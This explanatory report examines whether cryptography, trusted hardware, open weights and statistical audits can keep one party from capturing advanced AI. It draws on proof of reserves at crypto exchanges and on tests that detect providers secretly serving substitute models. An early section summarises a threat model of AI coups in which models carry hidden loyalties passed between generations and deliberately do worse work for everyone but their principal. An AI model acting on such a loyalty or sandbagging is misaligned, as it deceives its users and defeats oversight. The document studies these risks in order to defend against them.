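# Technical guarantees of access and verification as a safeguard against one party capturing AI capability

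## How one party could come to control advanced AI

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Training the strongest models takes so many specialised chips and so much money that only a few organisations do it, and most of them keep the weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. A hospital or ministry that relies on such a model depends on machines it does not own, and has to trust the owner about what those machines are running.

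Some researchers and engineers hope to reduce that dependence with cryptography, trusted hardware (chips that can report which program they are running) and models whose weights anyone may download. More ambitiously, they hope these tools could keep one company, one government or a small group from becoming the only holder of advanced AI. How much the tools can do depends on what form such control could take, and on the stages of building and running a model at which one party could gain it.

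### Capture and market leadership

Capture means that one party gains lasting, exclusive use of AI capabilities that others cannot match, obtain or check. Its extent depends on how large the gap is between what that party and everyone else can use, and on how long the gap lasts. Market share is a poor measure of capture, because a company can have the best model and most of the customers without capturing anything, provided it sells the same model it uses itself and rivals can catch up. A government laboratory with a secret model far ahead of all others would be a clear case of capture, even with no customers.

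In April 2025, the AI industry was concentrated but not captured. In Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. But the lead had passed between them, and all three sold access to their models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect the field to shrink. Training costs rise steeply (they cite an estimate of over a billion dollars for the largest training run by the start of 2027), while serving one more customer costs little, and that combination tends towards natural monopoly. A government might also merge the leading projects on security grounds. And a leader can extend a temporary advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

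A lead does not become capture after a fixed number of months. Developers already use their models internally for months before release, and few people would call that capture. But Forethought argues that if AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up, the same few months could mean an enormous difference in capability. Not every restriction on access is capture, either. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first. Even a critic of concentration might accept that limit because it was announced and had a safety reason, although OpenAI chose the testers.

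### Loyal systems and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine an extreme use of captured AI, in which a small group or a single person seizes control of a state with AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They start from the premise that even dictators have always needed soldiers to fight and officials to administer, any of whom may refuse. AI that can do this work removes that need, and Davidson et al. identify three risk factors that follow from this.

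One route is an AI workforce with singular loyalty to an institution's leader, meaning that it is trained to put that person's orders ahead of the law or the institution's purpose. This can happen openly. For example, a head of state could press, as commander-in-chief, for military robots that follow presidential orders, and a crisis could rush the purchase through without anyone settling what the robots should do when an order is illegal.

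Secret loyalties in AI models are harder to detect in advance. For example, the head of an AI company could replace its researchers with obedient AI systems and direct them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then help design the next and pass the loyalty on, until the army was using compromised systems. Auditors may miss the loyalty because they lack access to the training data and the model's internals, or because their own AI tools are weaker than the company's.

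The remaining factor, exclusive access, is the closest to one party capturing AI capability. It can arise when one project pulls far ahead of the others, or within a single project. In 2025 many employees of a leading laboratory could use its best model. Once a model is dangerous enough to restrict, the restrictions may apply to staff but not to the chief executive. Once AI does the research, few staff may remain. The paper noted that no rule at the time required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally.

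These factors reinforce one another. In particular, a secretly loyal system could undermine any promise of equal access by giving its principal full help and deliberately doing worse work for everyone else. Two people with accounts on the same model could then have very different capabilities available to them.

Alongside rules, audits and security, Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with several independent actors. It advises giving the public access to general strategic and intellectual abilities where possible. Otherwise, trusted actors should get the same level of access as the head of state and the project's executives. These actors could include the board, a large number of employees, auditors, legislators from more than one party, trusted foreign governments, journalists and academics. If even they cannot have a capability, they should at least see logs of its use. Hacking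 tools, however, should go first to those who defend critical systems, and military capabilities should be limited to a few actors and overseen by several government bodies.

The report argues from scenarios involving AI well beyond what existed when it was published, so it shows what could happen but not how likely it is. It concedes that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but answers that removing some of them requires another party's consent, and that a leader who never gets an easy opening may never try. That answer seems right, but the standard of equal access raises two practical difficulties, both of which come from how companies deliver models to their users. A legislator with an account on the service has no obvious way to tell whether the model behind it is the one the chief executive uses, and the report relies on auditors with deep access to the company to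 confirm such things. The report also observes that access to a model is worth less when the computing power needed to get the best out of it stays concentrated.

### How a provider serves a model

A provider is any party that runs a model and answers requests to it, whether or not that party trained the model. The provider loads the model's weights into the memory of accelerators, which are chips built for the bulk arithmetic that neural networks need. Customers' programs send requests to the provider's machines through an interface called an API. The API checks who sent each request, enforces usage limits and content rules, and passes the text to the model.

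The company that builds an application on the model usually puts a system prompt before the customer's words, containing standing instructions that the end user does not see, and the provider can add its own instructions. Serving software then batches the request with those of other customers, and the model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many models first produce long reasoning that the customer pays for but does not see. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of such services, reports that these hidden tokens often outnumber the tokens of the answer by more than ten to one.

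A provider can serve several models under one name, using a router, a program that picks a model for each request, to send easy questions to a smaller, cheaper one. It can also compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. Seventy billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 35 at 4 bits, so the compressed model fits on far fewer chips. Its answers are often close to the original's, but not the same. Both practices are ordinary engineering when the provider announces them. Serving a different, smaller or compressed model under the advertised name without saying so is model substitution, which can look identical from outside.

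| Part of the service | What the customer sees | What the provider alone controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A name on a price list | Which weights answer, and at what precision |
| Instructions | The customer's own prompt | Added instructions, filters and routing rules |
| Computation | The text and the time it took | Hidden reasoning, and the computing power behind each request |
| Payment | A token count and a bill | The meter |
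| Continuity | An answer or an error message | Who gets service, of what quality, and until when |

Zhou and colleagues define what the customer is paying for by two conditions. Let M\* be the model in the contract and S whatever the provider actually runs. First, for every request x, the distance D(S(x), M\*(x)) between the two probability distributions over possible outputs must be at most ε, a small allowance for harmless numerical differences between chips. Second, the charge must equal the published price for the tokens the service actually consumed. A customer who sees only individual outputs cannot detect a breach of either condition. Models choose their words partly at random, so almost any single answer could have come from either of two similar models, and nobody outside the provider can count tokens that it doesn't send out.

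Providers have their own reasons to limit what customers can see. Some APIs used to return the probabilities that a model assigned to candidate tokens, which help customers tell one model from another but also help people steal models. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used them to recover one layer of the weights of OpenAI's production models for under 20 dollars, and providers then restricted the feature. Stronger checks exist, but customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the ten cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider that Zhou and colleagues examined.

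A customer who buys through a reseller or gateway also has to trust its account of which upstream model receives the request. A large customer can sometimes avoid these arrangements by using a private deployment, in which the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. Banks, hospitals and governments commonly do this where a provider agrees.

### Where one party could take control

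The most obvious way for one party to control an advanced AI model is to keep its weights secret. Others can then run this closed-weight model only with the developer's permission or by stealing the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer gives up this kind of control over it but can still keep the weights of later models secret.

Model weights are useless without the computing power to run them. A party that held most of the world's accelerators could let everyone copy the weights and still be the only one able to run the model at scale or train its successor. Senior figures inside a company have similar control, because they decide which projects get the chips. A handful of firms design and manufacture accelerators, and those firms, or the governments over them, can decide who gets to buy them.

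Control of the service is more immediate. Whoever operates the API can refuse a customer, slow their access, or give a favoured customer better service. The operator can do this without changing the model's weights or owning any chips, since it can rent its machines.

Law can affect all of these at once. A government can merge private projects into one national project, forbid publication of weights, or order a provider to cut customers off, and an incumbent can lobby for licensing rules that only it can meet. Law could also require providers to allow checks, but so far it does little of this for customers. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU's AI Act, and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model processed a request.

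A mechanism that protects one of these points can leave the others unprotected. For example, published weights are of little use to someone who cannot get chips to run them, and even a perfect proof of which model answered a query is of no use to someone whose account the provider has closed.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Most technical checks on a provider draw on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find two different files that share one. The widely used function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba; for "Hello", they begin 185f8db3. Forethought suggests hashing a model's weights straight after training and storing the result in several safe places, so that people can later confirm that no one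 has tampered with the file. This check does not show whether the provider's accelerators are running that file.

A digital signature links a message to its signer. The signer makes signatures with a private key and publishes a matching public key for checking them. Suppose a developer signs the sentence "the weights of model A have the hash 2cf24dba…". If someone alters one character, the check fails. Anyone with the public key can therefore confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that sentence, but they can't tell from the signature whether it is true.

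Digital signatures call for some caution at present. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the details. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards (methods meant to withstand quantum computers) of NIST, the US standards agency, and that US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The US National Security Agency gave operators a list of algorithms to look for, which does not include hash functions. From that list, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that the very common signatures built on 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. On this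 reading, the older RSA method might serve as a stopgap, and the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA is sound. This is one expert's inference, not an official finding, but browser makers are moving the same way. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, reported that Google's Chrome plans to stop trusting certificate authorities that use one of those curves. Post-quantum schemes can also have weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though it affected no production system. Any guarantee meant to last for years therefore needs a way to replace its signature scheme.

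A commitment is a short published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. For example, an economist who wants to prove in December what she predicted in January can write down "recession" followed by a long random number and publish the hash of the whole line. In December she reveals the line, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that she has not changed her prediction. The random number prevents readers from discovering the prediction early by hashing "recession" and "no recession" and comparing the results with the published hash. A developer can likewise commit to a model's weights on the day of release while keeping them secret, and an auditor who later sees the weights in confidence can check that they are the same ones. The commitment gives no information about what other models the developer has.

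### Three test cases

Three cases help show how much technical guarantees of access and verification are worth against a provider that keeps the weights and the hardware. In the first, the provider secretly serves a weaker model while still charging for the one it advertises. In the second, users lose access overnight to a model they depend on, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. In the third, the provider uses a stronger model for its own purposes and never offers it to the public, and outsiders may not learn that it exists.

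## What a technical guarantee promises, and the argument for relying on one

A provider can promise to serve the model it advertises, to keep serving it, and not to keep a stronger one for its own use. Customers mostly have to take its word. A technical guarantee is a stated property that, under named assumptions, either holds or can be seen to have been broken, so customers would not have to trust the provider.

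### The four parts of a guarantee

A full statement of a guarantee specifies the property, the adversary who might break it, the assumptions, and what follows a breach. For example, a developer might publish a hash of a model's weights at release and later show the weights to an auditor. The property is that both files are the same. The adversary is the developer, who can alter the file and has a great deal of computing power. The guarantee assumes that nobody can find two files with the same hash, and that the auditor got the published hash from somewhere the developer cannot rewrite. The auditor will notice if the file has changed, but what happens next depends on whom the auditor may tell and what those people can do.

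Claims that omit one of these parts tend to sound stronger than they are. For example, "the weights are encrypted" doesn't specify an adversary. Encryption can prevent a thief who steals the disk from reading the weights, but not a provider who holds the key.

A contract gives the customer a claim after a breach, provided the customer finds out. A policy is the provider's own rule, which the provider can change. A law binds the provider without its consent, but somebody still has to discover the breach and enforce the law. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, was subject to all three. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, sued one of FTX's engineers in 2023. According to its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023), FTX's terms of service told customers that they kept title to their assets. Internal policy documents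 called for keeping those assets separate from the company's own, and federal law prohibited fraud. FTX's sister company Alameda spent the customers' money anyway, and for more than three years hardly anyone outside knew.

Some technical mechanisms prevent a breach outright. For example, a developer cannot delete a copy of the weights stored on a customer's own disk. Other mechanisms, like the commitment, leave the provider free to break its promise but make the breach visible. They help only if someone looks, convinces others of what they saw, and has the power to act. Most tools for verifying AI systems only expose breaches.

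### Two verification properties and four access properties

*Identity* means that an answer came from the named model in the named configuration, including the precision of the weights and any added instructions. A hospital would have this guarantee if each answer came with a proof that model A had produced it at 16 bits with the agreed system prompt. A signed statement of model A's hash is not quite enough, because the chips may be running a different file.

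*Completeness* means that the provider disclosed everything relevant, and the guarantee must include a definition of what counts as relevant. If inspectors could account for every large cluster of chips and what each was used to train, they might conclude that no undisclosed model above a certain size exists. A public register of three models with a proof for every entry would not show completeness, because every entry could be true even if the provider had a fourth model.

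*Availability* means that the service keeps responding to requests. If independent hosts in several countries run the same weights, requests succeed as long as one host is up. A contract that refunds customers for downtime compensates them but doesn't keep the service running.

*Non-discrimination* means that the provider cannot refuse or degrade service for chosen customers. A relay that forwarded requests without revealing anything that identified the sender would come close to guaranteeing this, because the provider could then serve only everyone or no one. An uptime of 99.9 per cent across all customers does not establish non-discrimination, because the provider could close one newspaper's account without changing the figure.

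*Parity* means that outsiders can use the same capability as the provider's own staff or its favoured customers. A legislator has parity with a chief executive if both can use the same model weights with the same tools, limits and computing budget. They do not have parity if both have accounts on the same model but the executive's requests can run for hours and the legislator's for only a minute.

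*Irrevocability* means that nobody can take access back once a user has it. A university that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines has irrevocable access. A developer can still cut off a customer whose encrypted copy needs a new key from the developer every month, even though that file is also on the customer's own machines.

Neither verification property implies any of the access properties. Suppose a provider publishes a complete and verified inventory of its models, including one marked "internal use only", and proves which model produced each answer. It serves only ten customers of its own choosing, and can close any account or shut down the service whenever it likes. Identity and completeness both hold, but all four access properties fail. Identity guarantees only that any answer that arrives came from the named model, so a provider that answers nobody still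 satisfies it. Completeness guarantees only that people know which models exist, and they can know about a model without being allowed to use it. Checking parity, however, does require at least some completeness, because nobody can confirm parity without knowing what the provider's staff use.

### The argument in five premises

Advocates of technical guarantees rarely write out the whole argument that these tools can stop capture. It seems to need five premises.

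| Premise | How it could fail | Where it comes under test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capture needs exclusive use of a capability, or a difference that others cannot detect | One party dominates openly, with a model that everyone else can use too | *What technical guarantees can and cannot prevent* |
| 2. People can state the opposing properties precisely | "Everything relevant" or "the same capability" resists definition | The definitions above |
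| 3. Mechanisms can secure those properties without trust in the provider | They cost too much, or work only while the provider cooperates | For identity: *Testing a served model against published weights*, *Proving which secret model produced an answer* and *Hardware that reports what software it is running*. For access: *Promises that access will continue*, *Published weights as access that cannot be withdrawn* and *Dividing control of a model among several parties* |
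| 4. The mechanisms cover the capabilities that matter | They cover public models while the strongest stay inside the company | *What outsiders cannot verify about a provider* |
| 5. Someone answers an exposed breach in time | The damage comes before the response | Proof of reserves, below |

If all five premises are true, a party that tries to capture AI capability either cannot do it or gets caught early enough for others to stop it. The second premise is fairly well supported, but it has two weaknesses. A guarantee of completeness misses anything left off its list of what is relevant, and a guarantee of parity has to cover computing power as well as model weights. The fifth premise matters only for mechanisms that expose a breach without preventing it, but most mechanisms are of this kind. There is little direct evidence on this premise from AI, where such mechanisms are new, but cryptocurrency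 exchanges have had a comparable one for over a decade.

### Proof of reserves at cryptocurrency exchanges

A cryptocurrency exchange pools its customers' coins in a few large accounts and keeps a private ledger of what it owes each of them. Customers see a balance on a screen and have to trust that the coins exist. When the exchange Mt. Gox went bankrupt in 2014, about 744,000 bitcoins were missing. According to Deng and Clark's *Xiezhi*, the loss had gone unnoticed for years.

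The developer Greg Maxwell had proposed a remedy in 2013, which *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) describes in detail. Suppose an exchange owes Ana 5 coins, Ben 3, Chloe 8 and Dev 4. For each customer it makes a leaf, which holds the customer's balance and a single hash computed from that balance, the customer's identifier and a random number. It then joins the leaves in pairs. The node above Ana and Ben holds their sum, 8, and a hash of that sum together with the two hashes below it. The node above Chloe and Dev holds 12 and a hash made the same way. The root joins these two nodes and holds the total, 20, and its own hash. The exchange publishes the root.

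To check her balance, Ana needs only her random number, Ben's leaf (without his name) and the node above Chloe and Dev. She recomputes her own leaf, then the node that holds 8, then the root. If her result matches the published root, the total includes her 5 coins. With a million customers, she would need only about 20 nodes. The exchange must also show that it controls at least 20 coins, for example by signing a fresh message with the private keys of accounts whose balances anyone can read on the blockchain.

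The scheme leaks private information, since Ana learns that some other customer has 3 coins and everyone learns the exchange's total. Exchanges cited the exposure of their totals and accounts as a reason to rely on trusted auditors instead, according to *Provisions*, a Princeton CITP blog post that accompanied the paper by Dagher and colleagues. The researchers removed the leak with zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement. They estimated that an exchange with two million customers could produce its proof on one machine in a few hours.

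Neither version can rule out undisclosed debts. The tree shows that the exchange owes at least the published total, but if the exchange has also borrowed 10 coins from a bank, that loan does not appear. Chainlink's *Exploring Proof of Solvency and Liability Verification Systems* acknowledges this limit, although Chainlink sells services in this area. Proof of reserves therefore lets customers verify particular entries but does not provide completeness in the sense above.

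An exchange can also leave customers out and hope they don't check. If U is the number of customers, F the number of false or missing entries and A the number of customers who check at random, the chance of escaping detection is at most (1 − A/U)^F. With a million customers, of whom 1 per cent check, an exchange that omits 1,000 of them escapes detection about once in 23,000 attempts. If it omits only the ten largest accounts, it escapes about 90 per cent of the time. Dagher and colleagues expect large customers to check more often than others, which would make omitting them riskier. But Chainlink warns that an exchange could choose whom to omit by watching who has signed up to check.

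A customer who finds her balance missing cannot prove it. Customers log in with passwords and sign nothing, so a third party cannot tell an honest complaint from a false one made to harm the exchange. Dagher and colleagues think settling such disputes "will likely require legal regulation". Proof of the exchange's assets is limited too, because an exchange can control a private key without owning the coins, which it may have borrowed for the day. Each proof also covers only a single moment. In the PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023), staff of the US audit regulator told investors that reports on reserves do not provide "any meaningful assurance". They added that an exchange's managers often choose the procedures and can decide whether to publish the results.

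### FTX and the gap between detection and remedy

Many exchanges had no proof of reserves in 2022, so the lack of one did little to distinguish FTX. The forum essay *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* nevertheless treats FTX as proof of what such checks can do. It says that exchanges used to claim they could not prove their holdings without exposing private data, that the industry then developed the hash tree, and that FTX exposed itself by not using it. The method was nine years old when FTX fell. In March 2014, Peter Todd pointed out gaps in it on the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist, including the assumption that an exchange would show every customer the same root. Kraken, which the essay praises, carried out its first proof of reserves that same month, according to Blockworks' *Are Exchanges Falling Short on Proof of Reserves Efforts?*. Binance, OKX and Bybit released reports or tools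 in the weeks after FTX collapsed.

It's also uncertain whether a proof would have caught FTX. Much of the missing money was ordinary currency that customers had wired to Alameda's bank accounts, and blockchains don't record bank transfers. FTX's software also gave Alameda's account an "allow negative flag", which let it run up a debt of about $8 billion. In a simple hash tree, one account at minus $8 billion would have cancelled out $8 billion owed to real customers. Dagher and colleagues' scheme prevents this by proving that no balance is negative. A rigorous proof covering every currency would have forced FTX either to reveal the shortfall or to leave out a great many customers, but a weaker proof might have falsely reassured people.

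On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported on a leaked Alameda balance sheet, and FTX customers began to withdraw their money. By late on 7 November executives knew that FTX could not pay everyone, and they acknowledged among themselves that the customers' assets had gone for good. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and prosecutors charged its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, on 9 December. The CFTC dates the misuse of customer funds from May 2019 at the latest. The shortfall came to light within days of the report, but the money had been gone for months. Customers could not withdraw their money when they needed it, whatever a bankruptcy court might recover later.

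Exposing a breach protects people only if the next check comes early enough for someone to confirm the breach and act on it before the damage is done. More frequent proofs shorten the wait for that check, but not the time needed to confirm the breach or act on it.

The three test cases differ a good deal by this measure. A provider that secretly serves a weaker model does damage gradually, and much of it is reversible. Customers who detect the substitution within a week can demand refunds or leave. When users lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overnight, the loss was obvious without cryptography, and the outcome for them depended on whether they had another model ready. The undisclosed stronger model is the hardest case. If Forethought is right that a few months' lead could become enormous once AI does the research, exposing the model after a few months may be too late.

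Customers of a crypto exchange can also move their coins elsewhere, and the fear of a run disciplines the exchange. AI customers can leave a provider only while another provider offers a comparable model, so this remedy weakens as one party captures more AI capability, and it may disappear.

Some of the hope rests on deterrence, since no response is needed if nobody cheats. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* argues for raising the chance of detection until cheating is no longer worthwhile. If a cheat gains G when undetected and loses L when caught, cheating is unattractive once the chance of detection exceeds G/(G + L). That threshold is 10 per cent when the loss is nine times the gain, and 90 per cent when the gain is nine times the loss. A party on the verge of lasting control over advanced AI has a vast amount to gain, and it may expect that soon nobody will be strong enough to punish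 it. As L approaches zero, even near-certain detection stops deterring. The fifth premise therefore looks sound for ordinary commercial cheating but doubtful for an attempt at capture that is close to success.

### Whether refusal amounts to a confession

*Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* also argues that companies and governments have no right to privacy of the kind that people have. It says they may keep legitimate secrets, but if a verification method can be shown to reveal none of those, they have no honest reason to refuse it, and refusing amounts to a confession. Dagher and colleagues came close to this argument in 2015, when they wrote that exchanges no longer had good reasons to withhold regular proofs of solvency.

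The strength of a refusal as evidence depends on how often honest parties refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of exchanges are insolvent and that 95 per cent of the insolvent ones refuse to publish a proof. If 2 per cent of solvent exchanges also refuse, an exchange that refuses has about a 71 per cent chance of being insolvent. If 60 per cent of solvent exchanges refuse, that chance is only about 8 per cent. The argument is therefore strong when honest parties rarely refuse, but each of the main objections to it gives them a reason to do so.

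One such reason is that an organisation already undergoes a different kind of check. Coinbase's *Proof of Liabilities Deep Dive* explains that the exchange is a public company whose accounts already establish its reserves, and that cryptographic accounting is not ready for use at scale. Crypto.com's case is harder to interpret. Its only proof of reserves dates from December 2022, while other exchanges now publish monthly, according to Wise (2026) in *Crypto.com hasn't published a proof of reserves in four years*. Because of that contrast, its failure to publish is stronger evidence of a problem than FTX's was in 2022, but it still falls well short of showing that money is missing.

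Security is another reason. An exchange that proves its holdings has to compute with private keys that it would otherwise keep offline. AI companies and governments have a further worry. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that even the location or capacity of computing equipment could reveal strategic information. A commenter on the forum essay added that a sufficiently cautious organisation will treat any outside access as a risk, and that those who propose a check should have to show the risk is small.

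The most serious objection is that many of the required methods do not exist yet. The essay's first example is a cloud company proving that it did not train AI on its customers' data. Another commenter doubted that anyone could prove this in zero knowledge in practice, given the amount of data involved, and called proofs about account balances the easy case. The UN board found no consensus on whether hardware-based verification between rival states is feasible, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Amodo, a company that builds such equipment, describes the state of the field in 2026 in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Its pilot for rechecking AI computations ran on a single rack of chips.

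The essay allows for cases where no harmless method exists, and there it treats only a refusal to help build one as suspicious. This narrower claim is reasonable, but it applies more strongly to some refusals by AI providers than to others. Publishing a commitment to the weights of a released model costs almost nothing and reveals nothing about them, so a provider that declines has little excuse. A provider that declines to prove the origin of every answer, or to open its data centres to inspection, may only be avoiding real costs and risks.

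### Structured transparency and the overseer

Whether a refusal is suspicious therefore depends on how harmless engineers can make verification. Structured transparency is a framework for doing this by specifying who should be able to learn what, when, and what they may do with it. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to AI and begins with the reasons that information is hard to share safely. Anyone who receives a copy can pass it on (the copy problem). A fact often comes tied to others that the sender would rather keep private, as when a driving licence shown to prove age also reveals an address (the bundling problem). The sender can also alter information before it arrives, so the recipient of an audited model may not be sure it is the one the auditor saw (the edit problem).

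A trusted inspector could deal with all three by looking at everything and reporting only the answer. But the inspector would then know more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge, so someone has to watch the inspector, and someone else has to watch that person. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. It is especially serious for efforts to prevent capture, because an agency that could see everything about every company's models would itself be well placed to exploit them.

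The framework's answer is to let an inspector learn a result without seeing the material behind it. Suppose a government institute wants to run a secret set of tests on a company's secret model. Both sides agree on a program, run it in a protected area of a processor, and see only the score. Bluemke and colleagues divide what this requires into five parts:

- Input privacy keeps the weights and the test questions hidden during the run.
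- Output privacy stops either side from working them out from the score.
- Input verification shows that the model is the one the company sells.
- Output verification shows that the agreed tests produced the score.
- Flow governance settles who may change any of these rules.

No single inspector then needs to see everything, but the parties still have to trust the program, the hardware and whoever controls the rules. The UN board doubts that such processors would keep data secret from every state. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* proposes that several parties share control of the rules, each with a veto, and calls this a genuine solution to the overseer problem. Sharing control does remove the single overseer, but the parties could still collude, and a company with a veto can block an inspection it expects to fail.

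Structured transparency also offers little protection against losing access. Bluemke and colleagues recommend letting researchers study a model through an API, partly because the owner can withdraw access if the model turns out to have harmful capabilities. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it lets the owner keep the power to revoke access, which an irrevocable guarantee would remove.

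## Testing a served model against published weights

A served model's identity is easiest to check when the developer has published the model's weights. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, because few customers own enough chips to run the larger ones. A customer who doubts that a company is serving the model it claims to serve can run a genuine copy on a rented machine and compare the two sets of answers, without asking anyone's permission. A single answer is weak evidence, so the customer has to compare many and test whether both sets could have come from the same model.

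### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) turned this comparison into a statistical test. The tester chooses a set of prompts, which in the paper were 25 short snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, each with an instruction to continue the paragraph. The tester then collects about ten continuations of each snippet from the API and the same number from the genuine weights, with the same settings.

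The next step is to score the similarity of any two continuations of the same snippet by counting the positions where their tokens match. Let A be the average score for two API continuations, R the average for two reference continuations, and C the average for one of each. The maximum mean discrepancy is A + R − 2C. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If instead, out of 50 positions, two API continuations match at 14 on average, two reference continuations at 12, and one of each at 10, the discrepancy is 14 + 12 − 20 = 6.

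Chance could produce a 6, so the tester randomly divides all the answers into two groups, recomputes the discrepancy, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If only 1 per cent of the shuffles give 6 or more, the API is probably not serving the reference model as published. A tester who uses the usual 5 per cent threshold will wrongly accuse about one honest provider in twenty. The test doesn't show what the provider changed or why.

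The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. In simulations with compressed and watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made), Gao and colleagues found a median power of 77.4 per cent at about ten samples per prompt, but power varied widely. Most APIs return plain text, so the tester has to compare characters instead of tokens, which weakens the test. With character comparison, the test always detected a model from another company and a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open-weight models. It detected a swap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions 75 per cent of the time and an 8-bit copy 7 per cent of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

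### Cheaper and less conspicuous tests

A dishonest provider could recognize ten identical requests in a row as a test and answer them from the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore send each prompt only once and take the prompts from real users' conversations. For each prompt, the tester generates 100 answers from the genuine weights, ranks them and the API's single answer by how unlikely their words are under the genuine model, and records the API answer's rank. If the API serves the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank, so the ranks spread out evenly over 100 prompts. Ranks that bunch together suggest a different model.

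This test needs only 100 API calls, but the tester has to generate 10,000 answers locally. It usually catches more than the discrepancy test does. Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sends a share of its traffic to a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Averaged over all possible shares, their test caught the provider 39 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for the discrepancy test with the same number of API calls. Both tests were useless against an 8-bit copy.

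An even cheaper test identifies models by their biases when asked to choose at random. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) built fingerprints from ten such one-word questions in four languages and collected them from 165 models for about $34. The reference can be any deployment the tester trusts, including the developer's own API, so the method also works on resellers of closed-weight models. When the threshold is set so that false alarms and misses are equally common, each occurs 7.3 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough for screening but not for accusing anyone, because if one endpoint in twenty served the wrong model, about 60 per cent of the alarms would be false. The error rate in practice is probably higher, because Bruckner's same-model comparisons split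 one collection of answers in half, and a change of provider shifts the fingerprint even when the model is the same.

All these tests can miss a provider that serves the right model most of the time. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both the average deviation and the worst single runs. For the average, it sends 12 fixed prompts 50 times each and compares the frequencies of the one-token answers with the probabilities that a trusted reference API reports. For the worst case, it collects 20 answers of 500 tokens each and looks at the worst of them. Among six outside companies hosting a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, DigitalOcean had the second-smallest average deviation but the largest deviations in single runs.

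### How often served models differ

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves one model) for four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from the genuine model as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Together.ai passed every test even though it disclosed using compression, so a pass doesn't prove that the provider runs the weights at full precision. Only one other provider disclosed a change of this kind. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded Together.ai.

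Unofficial resellers look worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they get it, often in countries where the developers do not sell. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested three closely. They used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap, which sends a few chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of 24 endpoints, the best match was not the advertised model. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On endpoints the researchers set up themselves, the tool wrongly flagged 3 per cent of cases with no substitution and missed 5 per cent of substitutions.

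| Audit | What the researchers tested | How many differed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models | 11 |
| Bruckner | 34 pairs of providers, each pair serving the same model | 10 |
| Wu and colleagues | 6 outside hosts of a DeepSeek model | 6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three shadow APIs | 11 |

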